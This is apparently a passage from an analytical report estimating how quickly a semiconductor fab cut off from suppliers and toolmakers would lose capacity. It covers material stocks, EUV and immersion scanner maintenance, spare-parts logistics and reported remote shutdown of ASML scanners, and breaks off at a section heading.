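Inspection and measurement tools rely on lamps, lasers and electron sources that weaken and may need replacing after several months to two years. Stages and detectors last longer but are hard to repair. The tools also need regular calibration against reference wafers with known features, using the toolmaker's software and procedures.

Unlike etching, inspection leaves the wafer unchanged, so a fab can skip it and keep making wafers. The loss of inspection is easy to underestimate because the count of finished wafers would look normal even if many were faulty. If a faulty etcher treats 20 wafers an hour, 240 wafers are suspect when the fab finds the fault after 12 hours, and 1,440 when it finds the fault after three days.

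An uncalibrated measurement tool may be worse than a stopped one. If it measures lines as narrower than they are, engineers will adjust a process that was working. If two measurement tools disagree, the fab may blame the etcher and open a chamber that has nothing wrong with it, which uses up seals and adds particles.

These problems would arrive when the fab most needed measurements, because it would be fitting substitute parts, postponing maintenance and using rings beyond their normal lifetimes. One kind of defect can also hide another. In the case Bhagvat and colleagues describe, particles from the etcher interfered with the search for the sources of defects at later steps.

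Sensor data can partly make up for missing wafer measurements. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling* explores how to infer an etch profile from readings taken inside the chamber, but it uses etch depths measured at 89 points on each wafer for comparison. A fab could rely on such a model for a while, but as parts aged or changed, it would need new measurements to confirm that the model still worked.

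### Stocks and shelf lives of process materials

How long a material lasts depends on its shelf life and the amount in stock. Both vary by product, and fabs rarely disclose their stocks. The ranges below are rough estimates that include large suppliers to the whole industry.

| Material | Typical shelf life | Usual stock | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 3–12 months, in cold storage | 4–12 weeks | About 6, mostly Japanese |
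| Specialty gases | 1–3 years or more for most | 4–12 weeks | 2–6 for most gases |
| Polishing slurry | 6–12 months, without freezing | 4–8 weeks | About 6 |
| Precursors (chemicals that form deposited films) | 6 months to several years | 4–12 weeks | About 5, but sometimes only 1 for a compound |
| Helium | No limit as gas; 5–7 weeks in a liquid container before it starts to vent | 2–6 weeks | About 6 distributors, few producing countries |

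A fab has fewer suppliers to choose from than exist worldwide. It tunes each step to one photoresist or slurry and may have approved only one supplier for it. Switching to another supplier requires new tests, and a new photoresist may also require new exposure settings.

Shelf life limits how much a fab gains from a warning. If a fab buys extra photoresist with a six-month shelf life on the first day of a 150-day warning period, the photoresist has about one month left when the cut-off begins. Photoresist degrades gradually, so a fab could test expired stock and keep using it, but particles and changes in its sensitivity become more likely. Most bottled gases last much longer, so a fab with enough storage space could build up a year's supply.

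Bulk liquids such as sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide could run out even sooner, because a fab uses too much of them to store more than a few days' to a few weeks' worth. Many chip-producing regions have plants that make these liquids, and how long an isolated fab there can keep running may depend on whether those plants have power and raw materials.

A fab that halved its wafer starts could make an eight-week supply of slurry last about 16 weeks, and it could reserve the remaining starts for AI chips. Cutting starts would stretch a helium supply less, since some helium escapes from storage whether or not the fab is making wafers.

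### Material shortages in 2019, 2022 and 2026

Three recent shortages show how long stocks and substitutes lasted, though no fab lost all outside supply in any of them. On July 4, 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring separate licenses for exports of three materials to South Korea: the photoresist used with EUV scanners, the hydrogen fluoride used in etching and cleaning, and a plastic used in displays. Japan supplied about 90 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist and more than 40 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had one to three months of stock.

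Neither company reported stopping production. Japan approved the first photoresist shipments after about five weeks, and Samsung reportedly bought more from a Japanese-owned venture in Belgium. Approval for liquid hydrogen fluoride took about four months, during which South Korean firms increased their own supply. A stock of two or three months was therefore enough to cover a licensing delay and give substitutes time to arrive. The photoresist case provides little evidence about the effect of losing Japanese suppliers altogether, since the replacement was partly Japanese.

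Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep ultraviolet scanners. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half the world's supply for this use, and both stopped within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported closing a fab. Many had at least two months' stock, and some had found other suppliers after a price jump in 2014. Chinese producers replaced much of the lost supply. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting 40 percent of its neon from South Korean sources.

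Helium has been scarce for most of 2026. Etchers and deposition tools use it to cool wafers, and EUV scanners use it to cool some of their parts. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran War cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could replace helium in some uses but might cost 10,000 times as much.

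Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China then restricted its own helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). By mid-July, however, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

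In early November, about eight months after the war began, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that it had enough stock and saw almost no chance of being affected. Stocks alone cannot explain eight months of production, because liquid helium starts to vent after a few weeks. Fabs must have kept running mainly on helium from other places.

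When the world lost 30 percent of its helium, the rest could go to whoever paid most, but a blockaded fab would lose all its deliveries at once. It would have only the few weeks' supply in its tanks, which it could stretch by saving helium for the steps that require it and, if it had the equipment, by recovering some of what it used.

### Depletion times

The table gives the time from the start of physical isolation, assuming no warning, normal output and one to three months' stock of wearing parts. It uses the estimates above for materials. After a toolmaker withdrawal, the rows for materials and polishing pads would mostly not apply. "Weak" marks entries based mainly on rough estimates or a poor source.

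| Item | First losses | Nearly all gone or overdue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk acids and hydrogen peroxide, without local supply | Several days to 4 weeks | Same | Weak |
| Helium | 2–6 weeks | Same | Weak for stocks |
| Polishing slurry | 4–8 weeks | Same | Weak |
| Photoresist, specialty gases and precursors | 4–12 weeks | Same | Weak; varies by product |
| Polishing pads | 1–3 months | A few days later | Weak |
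| Edge rings | 1–3 months | 6 weeks to 4 months | Trade press for ring life; stock assumed |
| Filters in coating and cleaning tools | 1–3 months | 4–9 months | Weak |
| Electrostatic chucks | 1–3 months | 11–13 months | Weak: one seal maker's customer and a repost |
| Light sources in inspection tools | 1–3 months | 1–2 years | Weak |
| Vacuum pumps, without overhaul | 1–3 months | 2–5 years | Weak |
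| Wafer robots | Several months | 5–10 years | Weak |
| RF generators, without repair | Several months | More than 10 years | Weak |

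## Lithography scanners: what wears out and who replaces it

If an etcher breaks, a fab can often move its work to another company's tool, but it can move an EUV layer only to another of ASML's EUV scanners or, with multi-patterning, to immersion scanners. EUV scanners are also unusually hard to keep running. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that each machine has about 700,000 parts, including those in its subsystems, and that an ASML support engineer trains for close to a year before working on one unsupervised.

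The scanner has a light source and a set of mirrors and moving stages that use the light to copy the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The light source wears out much faster than the rest. ASML rarely publishes how long particular parts last, so intervals given here without a citation are rough engineering estimates.

### Tin droplets and the drive laser

An EUV scanner makes its light from tin. A droplet generator melts very pure tin and forces it through a fine nozzle, producing a stream of droplets, each narrower than a human hair. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML says its latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second.

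Tin impurities can partly block the nozzle. The droplets then drift off course, the laser hits them off-center, and the light weakens or flickers. Engineers can correct the aim for a while, but eventually they have to replace the droplet generator and align the new stream with the laser. Newer sources can take on more tin while running, so an empty tank is less often the reason for a replacement.

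The drive laser, a large carbon dioxide laser, comes from the German company Trumpf. Its optics age, and its power supplies and gas blowers can fail. In Schilling's interview *The reliability of our products is key*, Martin Sauter, who heads service for these lasers, puts their availability at over 99 percent. Trumpf trains ASML's staff to carry out more than 95 percent of service actions on the laser, and Trumpf's specialists do the rest. A fab that lost ASML's service would therefore lose most of the people who service the laser, even if Trumpf were still willing to help.

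Very high availability in one subsystem doesn't guarantee it for the scanner. If a scanner had ten subsystems that each worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, all ten would be working only about 90 percent of the time.

### The collector mirror

The collector is a curved mirror more than 60 cm across that sits just below the plasma, gathers its light and sends it toward the rest of the scanner. Tin from the droplets settles on the mirror, and wherever the layer is more than a few nanometers thick, the mirror reflects almost no light, according to Böwering and Meier (2020), in *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light*. Tin also collects on the chamber walls, where the laser can melt it. Because the mirror faces upward, drops a few millimeters wide can then fall onto it.

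Hydrogen flowing through the source at low pressure slows the tin down. Hydrogen at higher pressure would stop more tin but also absorb more of the light. The EUV light splits some of the hydrogen into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas that the pumps remove. This reaction keeps the mirror clean only if tin arrives slowly enough, as *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) explains. A worn droplet generator that scatters more tin can therefore also shorten the collector's life. Hydrogen is also too slow to clear deposits thicker than several tens of micrometers.

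As the collector dims, the scanner has to expose each wafer for longer to give the photoresist the same dose of light, so the first sign is lower throughput. ASML rates its NXE:3800E scanner at 230 wafers an hour, or 15.7 seconds per wafer. Suppose that 10 of those seconds are exposure and the rest is handling and movement. If the collector loses 20 percent of its light, exposure takes 12.5 seconds and the rate falls to about 198 wafers an hour. If it loses half, the rate falls to about 140. A fab that couldn't get a replacement could therefore keep using a collector long past its normal replacement date, as long as the remaining light was even enough to print the pattern properly.

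How quickly a collector reaches that point depends on how much reflectivity it loses per pulse. A source that fires 60,000 pulses a second for 12 hours a day produces about 2.6 billion pulses daily. A collector that loses 0.05 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses is down by 20 percent after about five months. At twice that rate, it takes 11 weeks.

Once the collector mirror's reflectivity falls too far, engineers stop the scanner, open the source, swap the mirror and pump the chamber back down to vacuum. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) attributes a considerable part of the source's downtime budget to the collector. It describes the collector as an expensive consumable that can be cleaned, refurbished and reused. The supply of collectors therefore depends on refurbishment as well as new production.

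A cut-off fab might be able to clean some collectors itself. Böwering and Meier dropped molten tin onto silicon wafers, some with the same kind of mirror coating as a collector, and tried several ways of removing it. A jet of carbon dioxide snow from a hand-held gun removed it within seconds, although a less pure grade of the gas left a thin residue. When they seeded the tin with crystals of gray tin, a brittle form of the metal, and cooled it to between −30 °C and −50 °C, it turned brittle and came loose in less than 24 hours. Their samples were flat and at most six inches across, so a fab would still have to make either method work on a large curved mirror without scratching it. If the coating is damaged, the mirror needs recoating, which very few companies can do.

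### Hydrogen, pumps and exhaust

EUV scanners work in a near-vacuum because air absorbs the light. Pumps on the floor below keep the pressure down, and exhaust equipment makes the scanners' used hydrogen safe to release. If either stops, the scanner stops too.

In *Data-driven continuous improvement in the sub-fab is critical for HVM EUV lithography*, Tallo warns that a vacuum system failure causes as much lost production as a failure in the scanner itself. Tallo works for Edwards, which makes the vacuum systems. By the time of the paper, Edwards had collected data from every installed EUV vacuum system, more than 100 in all. For each kind of repair, it records how often the repair is needed, how long it takes and whether the spare part was in the same room or another building.

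An estimate of EUV capacity should include these pumps even though ASML doesn't make them. A law restricting ASML could still allow Edwards to service the pumps, while physical isolation would end service from both companies. The fab also needs a steady supply of hydrogen, which many industrial regions can make locally.

### From the mask to the wafer

EUV masks are patterned mirrors. A pellicle, a membrane far thinner than a hair, sits a few millimeters in front of the mask to keep particles out of focus. Light crosses it twice, so a pellicle that lets through 90 percent each time passes 81 percent in total. Heat and hydrogen gradually weaken the membrane. If it tears, fragments can spread inside the scanner.

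The fab's mask shop can usually replace a pellicle without ASML, and the pellicles come from materials suppliers that might keep delivering after toolmakers withdraw. Some fabs also print certain layers without a pellicle, which loses less light but requires more mask inspection. That inspection is another dependency, because Gilli and colleagues say the Japanese company Lasertec has a near-monopoly on tools that check masks at the EUV wavelength.

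A dirty mask is especially harmful to AI chips. The largest fill nearly the whole area that a scanner can print in one exposure, so the mask holds only one copy of the chip. A particle in a critical spot on the mask would ruin every chip on the wafer, compared with one in eight if the mask held eight smaller chips.

After the mask, the light reflects off a series of projection mirrors made by the German optics company Zeiss. Designers expected most EUV optics to last as long as the machine, according to *Discharge-produced plasma extreme ultraviolet (EUV) source and ultra high vacuum chamber* (2014), although carbon deposits, oxidation and blistering can degrade them. Small losses compound from mirror to mirror, so if ten mirrors each lost 1 percent of their reflectivity, about 10 percent less light would reach the wafer.

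Photoresist can speed up this decline. Gilli and colleagues explain that it gives off molecules during exposure that can contaminate the optics, so suppliers have to show that a new resist gives off few enough. A fab that ran out of its approved photoresist and rushed in a substitute could damage mirrors meant to last for decades, and it could not replace them without ASML and Zeiss.

A moving stage must position the wafer under the light to within about a nanometer. Sensors drift, clamps wear, and particles under the wafer lift it slightly out of focus. The main sign of these problems is overlay error, the distance between a printed layer and its correct position on the layer beneath. The fab finds this error by measuring finished layers, so the scanner can appear to work normally while the error grows, and a fab that has lost its inspection tools may miss it.

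The fab's own technicians can run test wafers, feed corrections into the scanner and do simple cleaning. They can also run each wafer's critical layers on the same scanner, so that its errors partly cancel out, but wafers then wait longer. Replacing a stage, a sensor or a clamp generally takes ASML's engineers, calibration software and special tools. Losing access to the software would make these repairs harder over time, whereas a deliberate remote shutdown would stop the scanner at once.

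Some of the skill is hard to write down. Gilli and colleagues mention an engineer who felt a slight warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the scanner would have stopped immediately.

| EUV part | Rough service interval | First signs of trouble | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Swap every 1–6 months | Weak or unstable light | ASML |
| Drive laser | Replace parts over one to several years | Falling laser power | ASML, with Trumpf for the rest |
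| Collector | Swap every 3–12 months | Lower throughput, uneven exposure | ASML, with refurbishment off site |
| Pellicle | Replace after 10,000 wafers or more | Less light, particles on the mask | Fab's mask shop |
| Projection mirrors | No planned replacement | Slow loss of light, distorted patterns | ASML and Zeiss |
| Stages and wafer clamp | Check daily, clean every few weeks, replace parts every few years | Overlay and focus errors | Fab for checks, ASML for repairs |
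| Pumps and exhaust equipment | Overhaul every 1–5 years | Rising pressure, vibration | Equipment maker |

### How much of the time EUV scanners work

The newest figures are for high-NA scanners, EUV scanners that collect light over a wider angle to print finer patterns. They were available 84 percent of the time in July 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*), which is about 27 hours of downtime per machine per week. ASML was aiming for 90 percent in the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term, which would cut the downtime to 17 and 12 hours. Only ten of these scanners were running, so one machine down for a whole month would lower the fleet's average for that month by ten percentage points.

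The best recent figure for standard EUV scanners comes from a weaker source. In *Inside ASML*, an investment blog, The Dutch Investors report hearing on a tour of the company that EUV machines work 80–85 percent of the time and deep ultraviolet machines over 95 percent. The blog miscalculates the resulting EUV downtime as 4.8–5.5 hours a day; the correct range is 3.6–4.8. The 80–85 percent figure also looks low next to van Gerven's account, which describes 84 percent as below what is expected of mature production equipment. Standard scanners in a well-run fab are probably available closer to 90 percent of the time. In the mid-2010s, before EUV entered volume production, availability was often around 70 percent.

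Different definitions of downtime can also explain part of the gap. SEMI E10, the industry standard that Tallo describes, counts both scheduled maintenance and waiting for parts as downtime. A toolmaker or fab that leaves out planned maintenance will report higher uptime for the same machine.

All these figures come from scanners with ASML's full support, so they are only a starting point for an estimate. A fab with 20 scanners at 90 percent availability has about 340 hours of scanner downtime every week, which gives a sense of how much skilled work that support involves. If repairs took twice as long without ASML's engineers, and every stoppage could still be fixed, availability would drop to about 82 percent.

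Losing a high-NA scanner may matter less for now than losing a standard one. Intel began volume production with high-NA scanners in July 2026, but the layers it prints on them are "dual-qualified", according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can also print those layers on standard EUV scanners, if it has enough.

### Immersion scanners

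Immersion scanners need no tin, collector or vacuum, which helps explain their higher availability. Their light comes from an excimer laser, which sends electric discharges through a mixture of gases. Each discharge erodes the electrodes inside the laser chamber. The laser compensates by raising the voltage, so engineers can tell from a rising voltage that the chamber is nearing the end of its life.

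Chamber life depends on the number of pulses fired, so a busy scanner wears one out sooner. If a chamber lasts 40 billion pulses and the laser fires 6,000 times a second for 30 percent of the time, it needs replacing after about eight and a half months. Trained engineers can usually replace one within a day. Chambers and laser optics come from the laser's maker, so a fab whose scanners have Gigaphoton lasers might keep getting them after ASML and Cymer had withdrawn.

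The immersion hood keeps the water in place under the lens. Bubbles, fibers and particles in that water cause defects, so the hood needs frequent cleaning. ASML's *Strengthening our customers’ trust*, an internal article from about 2021, describes how a team investigated downtime at Fab 15B, a plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, where hood cleaning was taking more than 300 hours of scanner time a month. The team developed a cleaning wafer that could run during production. It solved 80 percent of the contamination problems and raised output by 1,700 wafers a day. These figures are consistent, since saving 80 percent of 300 hours a month frees about eight hours a day across the plant's scanners, and 1,700 wafers in eight hours is about 210 an hour, a plausible rate for such machines.

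TSMC's staff could presumably keep using the cleaning wafer without ASML. But finding the cause and devising the remedy took a team from the toolmaker, and a fab that was cut off would have to solve its next contamination problem alone.

The lens of an immersion scanner ages over years as intense light changes the glass. The scanner corrects for much of this by shifting lens elements slightly, but replacing an element is far harder. Wayne Allan, who ran ASML's customer support during the COVID pandemic, told the trade publication Link Magazine about a scanner in Japan that needed a new lens element while the country was in lockdown. The scanner could have been down for six to nine months. Instead, a Zeiss specialist trained local engineers by video and guided them through the replacement, which required millimeter precision.

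This case suggests that remote advice can replace a specialist's visit even for a very difficult repair, but the local engineers had the right part and Zeiss's help. A blockaded fab with a working data connection might manage the same repair if the element were already in a nearby warehouse. If the toolmaker withdrew, the scanner would stay down unless the fab's own people could work out the procedure.

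### Testing the six-month figure

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, write that immersion scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. They recommend ending this service in China for machines that can help make advanced chips.

Fedasiuk and Torres's only source for the six months is CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank. The commentary attributes the figure to "one semiconductor manufacturing expert" and gives no data. The expert was describing ASML's tools in general, but Fedasiuk and Torres apply the figure to immersion scanners. Both publications therefore rely on one person's estimate, and both use it to argue for restricting service.

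The figure is plausible for a major scheduled overhaul by ASML's specialists, but it can't cover all the maintenance an immersion scanner needs. TSMC's staff cleaned hoods far more often than twice a year. Even a scanner that works 95 percent of the time is down for about 36 hours in an average month. Other parts, including most of the lens, last much longer than six months.

CNAS also says cutting off maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. It gives no separate evidence for this and doesn't say how many machines would stop or how much slower the others would run. ChinaTalk's experts made a similar forecast, but the two may come from some of the same people, so their similarity adds little confidence.

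Toolmakers schedule maintenance before most parts fail, so a maintenance interval is usually shorter than the time to failure, though the two are often confused. A scanner that misses its scheduled maintenance may run for months more, perhaps with less light, larger overlay errors or more defects. The EUV collector in the earlier example reaches a 20 percent loss after about five months, but the scanner would still print 140 wafers an hour with half its light gone.

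The error can also make a fab's prospects look too good, because a random failure can happen before the next service is due. If a scanner averages one random failure a year that the fab can't fix, there is a 39 percent chance of such a failure within the first six months, even if ASML finished a perfect overhaul the day before it left. For each part, an estimate therefore needs separate inputs for how performance declines after a missed service and how often the part fails without warning.

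### Parts, service tools and repairs

ASML stores spare parts for its scanners both near the fab and farther away. The nearest are at the fab or in a local warehouse, where contractors handle the stock. Regional hubs hold parts that a single fab seldom needs, and the rarest may have to come from the Netherlands or directly from a supplier. ASML has more than 50 local warehouses, according to Randstad's *Warehouse manager*, an advertisement for a job at ASML. Many have cleanrooms for inspecting parts and preparing them for use.

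ASML made about 150,000 parts shipments a year as of 2018, according to DHL's *Focus on the details*. It had more than 6,000 machines in customers' fabs, according to the internal article from about 2021. That works out to roughly 25 shipments per machine per year, or one every two weeks. The estimate is rough because the figures are from different years and some shipments only move stock between warehouses. EUV scanners probably need more shipments than the average machine.

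ASML says it fills over 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours. At 25 requests a year per machine, a fab with 20 scanners would still wait more than a day for about five parts a year. When the local warehouse lacks a part, ASML can send it by emergency shipment, often by air. The company reported cutting these shipments by 20 percent around 2021.

Some repairs also need service tools, such as lifting frames, alignment instruments and calibrated measuring devices. Many are too expensive and too rarely used for every fab to own a set, so ASML stores them in its warehouses and moves them between customers. Between jobs they need cleaning and sometimes recalibration. A fab could have the right spare module but be unable to install it because the tool was in another country.

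ASML's *Customer support* describes a portal where customers can download documentation and software tools, so a fab that loses access has only the copies it has already saved.

Most broken modules leave the region for repair. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* set a target of repairing 10 percent of parts locally by 2025. Even if the company beat that target, the nearest repair center may not handle the modules a fab most needs. Trumpf has centers in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that supply spare parts for its lasers. A fab in Taiwan would be close to one of them, but that center would also need parts from abroad.

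ASML also learns from data on all its machines. IO+'s *ASML's drive for innovation and performance* (2024) describes a database that tracks how parts perform over time and a department of about 200 reliability engineers who use such data. Szarszewski's *Predictive Analytics of Defective Machinery Parts in Reverse Supply Chain* forecast the monthly flow of broken parts back to ASML with low error. A single fab has too few failures to make a similar forecast for each part.

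When a component fails often, ASML can redesign it. DHL reports about 6,000 engineering changes a year. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, by Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, compares four ways of introducing an improved component across a fleet. A cut-off fab would be left with the versions it already has, including any with known weaknesses.

### The study of long stoppages

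A supply system can do well on average and still leave a few scanners down for a long time. Suppose one scanner has 50 four-hour stoppages in a year, and another has 49 two-hour stoppages and one of 102 hours. Both lose 200 hours, but the second is much more disruptive because the fab has to find other capacity for more than four days.

ASML's customers had become more concerned about such rare, long stoppages by 2017, when the company began to review how it supplied service. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (Lamghari-Idrissi, van Hugten and colleagues, 2022) describes how ASML changed the measures it used to judge its service and the way it planned its stock of spare parts and service tools. ASML tested the new system in pilots and extended it to customers worldwide in 2020. The number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20 percent,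 which the study values at €1.5 billion a year for the chip industry.

The direction of the result is believable, but its size is less certain. Two of the four authors worked at ASML. The company also applied the new system to its whole fleet, so no fabs remained on the old one for a later comparison. The pandemic and ASML's effort to make its regional teams more independent came at about the same time, and either could have made the result larger or smaller.

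ASML removed about a fifth of the extremely long stoppages, using a worldwide stock of parts, its own engineers and years of planning. The remaining four-fifths matter at least as much to a cut-off fab, because many of them would become permanent without ASML. So would some shorter stoppages that now end when a part arrives the next day.

### When only the local stock is left

ASML plans local stock to last until the next delivery and has long tried not to hold more than necessary. In 2006 it adopted a planning model that, based on the model's own calculations, could cut the cost of spare parts in local warehouses by 30 percent, according to Cursor's *Plans for the perfect pit stop*. Service also improved. Such planning depends on further deliveries, so stock that seemed ample can look thin the day after they are cut off.

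Suppose a fab's scanners use 50 kinds of critical module, each kind fails once every two years on average across the whole fab, and the local warehouse holds one spare of each. If ASML replaces each used spare within a week, the warehouse will be out of the needed spare in only about 1 percent of failures.

After a cut-off, the fab can't replace the spare modules it uses. It can expect about 12 of these failures in the first six months, and its stock will cover 11 of them on average. There is a 74 percent chance that at least one kind of module fails twice in that time, leaving a scanner without a part. By the end of the first year, the fab can expect 25 failures, with no part for about five of them. It would still have around 30 unused modules, but none of the kinds it needs. This calculation also assumes that the fab's own staff can install every module, which is optimistic for EUV scanners.

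Parts with a regular replacement schedule would run out sooner. A fab with 20 EUV scanners that replaces each droplet generator every three months uses nearly seven a month. Ten spares would last about six weeks, and every generator would be overdue for replacement about four and a half months after the cut-off. The scanners could run beyond that date, but with less stable light and probably more tin on their collectors. Refilling or rebuilding old generators would give the fab more time if it could make clean nozzles and handle very pure tin.

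Immersion scanners would probably last longer on a spare-parts stock of the same size because they stop less often and have no parts that wear out as quickly as the EUV source. But their laser chambers still need replacing. If each chamber lasts eight and a half months and the chambers are of mixed ages, a fab with no spares would have overdue chambers in about half its lasers after a little more than four months, though many could keep firing for some time after that.

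## Reported ability to disable EUV scanners remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML can shut down its EUV scanners remotely, and that TSMC also has ways to disable the scanners it uses if China invades Taiwan. A scanner that loses ASML's service can otherwise keep printing until a part wears out or fails, so a remote shutdown would stop it sooner. The report relies on anonymous sources and the technical details are not public, so an estimate of lost output should include results both with and without a shutdown.

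### What Bloomberg published

Bloomberg Law published *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* on May 21, 2024, and the South African news site TechCentral republished it in full. Two unnamed people said US officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials they were worried about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said the Dutch government had met with ASML about the threat, and that ASML reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks, but the article doesn't give the results.

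The sources said ASML can remotely force its EUV scanners to shut off as part of the regular servicing and updates they need. The sources also said the scanners quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The article contains no such claim about immersion scanners or other companies' tools.

The article names TSMC as an example of a customer with a joint service contract, under which the customer does part of the routine maintenance and has access to its machines' systems. It doesn't explain how TSMC would disable a scanner, or whether an invader could turn it back on.

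ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defense and commerce departments didn't respond.

The central claim is secondhand, since it comes from two people describing what ASML had told the Dutch government. ASML had an interest in reassuring officials, and the article mentions no test or demonstration. But the claim is technically plausible. Richard Gordon, a former vice president at the research firm Gartner, said in The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) that ASML regularly updates its software remotely and could shut machines down that way.

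### Later statements

ASML also declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register or with The Next Web for *Chip wars* (2024), but it confirmed to The Register that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

On May 23, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. Wu replied that "it can be done" with today's chipmaking technology, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He added that this was true of any machine "linked online", in any industry. His answer supports the idea that chip machines can be shut off remotely, but it doesn't show that Taiwan's government knew of a specific arrangement with ASML.

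Two of the three main reporters, Baazil and Koc, later wrote a book about ASML, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (2025). They say ASML employees told Dutch officials that they could stop the machine remotely, and that governments include this in their war simulations. They also say a Taiwanese minister confirmed that the kill switch exists. If they mean Wu, that is stronger than what Wu said. The book adds some detail, but it isn't independent confirmation.

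In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (November 20, 2025), ASML called claims in a new Dutch book "highly inaccurate". It didn't name the book, which is probably Baazil and Koc's. ASML denied offering to act on behalf of any government or knowingly breaking agreements with governments. It didn't mention a kill switch, so the statement doesn't settle whether one exists.

In June 2026, US officials said they suspected that an EUV scanner had reached China, which ASML denied. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes an internal ASML presentation listing 314 EUV scanners in operation and 26 retired, none in China. According to the presentation, the scanners communicate continuously with ASML, which can detect interruptions and unusual activity. This shows that ASML monitors its scanners, but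 not that it can disable them remotely.

That July, the Dutch trade minister answered questions from parliament about the allegation. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the minister said the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries. Under that policy, the government would probably stay silent whether or not a remote shutdown was possible.

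Bloomberg's sources for the 2024 report described only an ability to force EUV machines to shut off, but some retellings suggest a purpose-built device. Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026), for example, describes the report as saying that ASML "places a kill switch" in its EUV machines.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" for at least three things:

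- A stop command makes a working scanner stop.
- A withheld authorization or update deprives the scanner of something it needs from ASML to keep running, or to keep running well.
- A loss of service leaves the scanner running until something breaks that the fab can't fix.

Bloomberg's sources claimed that ASML can issue a stop command. They linked the command to servicing and updates, so it isn't clear whether ASML could use it at any time or only during that work. None of the reports says that EUV scanners need regular permission from ASML to keep running, so the idea that an authorization would expire is a guess.

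The evidence that losing service would stop the scanners is much stronger than the evidence that ASML can disable them remotely, since ASML itself confirms how much maintenance its machines need. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". According to The Register, his reason was that TSMC depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg treated his remark as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order, but TSMC would depend on that connection even if ASML had no way to stop a scanner.

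It is not publicly known whether ASML could still stop a scanner that had lost its connection to outside networks, as could happen in a war. It is also not publicly known who has the authority to order a stop, whether anyone could reverse it, or how long that would take.

### Effect on the estimate

If a captured fab had enough EUV capacity for 20,000 wafers a month, and that capacity fell steadily to zero over six months without service, the scanners could process another 60,000 wafers before they stopped. The table compares this with what would happen under each kind of kill switch.

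| Case | EUV capacity | Further wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service only | Falls to zero over six months | 60,000 |
| Loss of service, and authorizations expire at an even rate over three months | Falls to zero over three months | 25,000 |
| Permanent stop on the first day | Zero at once | 0 |
| Stop reversed after one month, with no service | Zero for a month, then falls over six months | Up to 60,000, a month late |

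A reversible stop mostly delays production, because droplet generators and collectors wear out through use and an idle scanner hardly uses them. Total output would probably still be somewhat below 60,000, because photoresist ages during the wait, some half-finished wafers may spoil, and the fab might struggle to restart and recalibrate the scanners without ASML's engineers.

Even if its EUV scanners stopped permanently, a fab could keep shipping finished chips for a while. Wafers get most of their EUV layers fairly early in production. If a wafer takes six months to finish and gets its last EUV layer after four, the fab could keep finishing chips for about two more months, as long as its other tools and materials lasted. It could also try to print some of the EUV layers with immersion scanners, which the reported shutoff doesn't cover.

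A permanent stop requires that the ability works, that someone orders the stop in time, that it takes effect, and that nobody can reverse it. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent. The average outcome in the example would then be about 35,000 wafers, but the fab would probably process either almost no more wafers or close to 60,000, so an estimate should report the two cases separately.

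### The case for a shutdown as a deterrent

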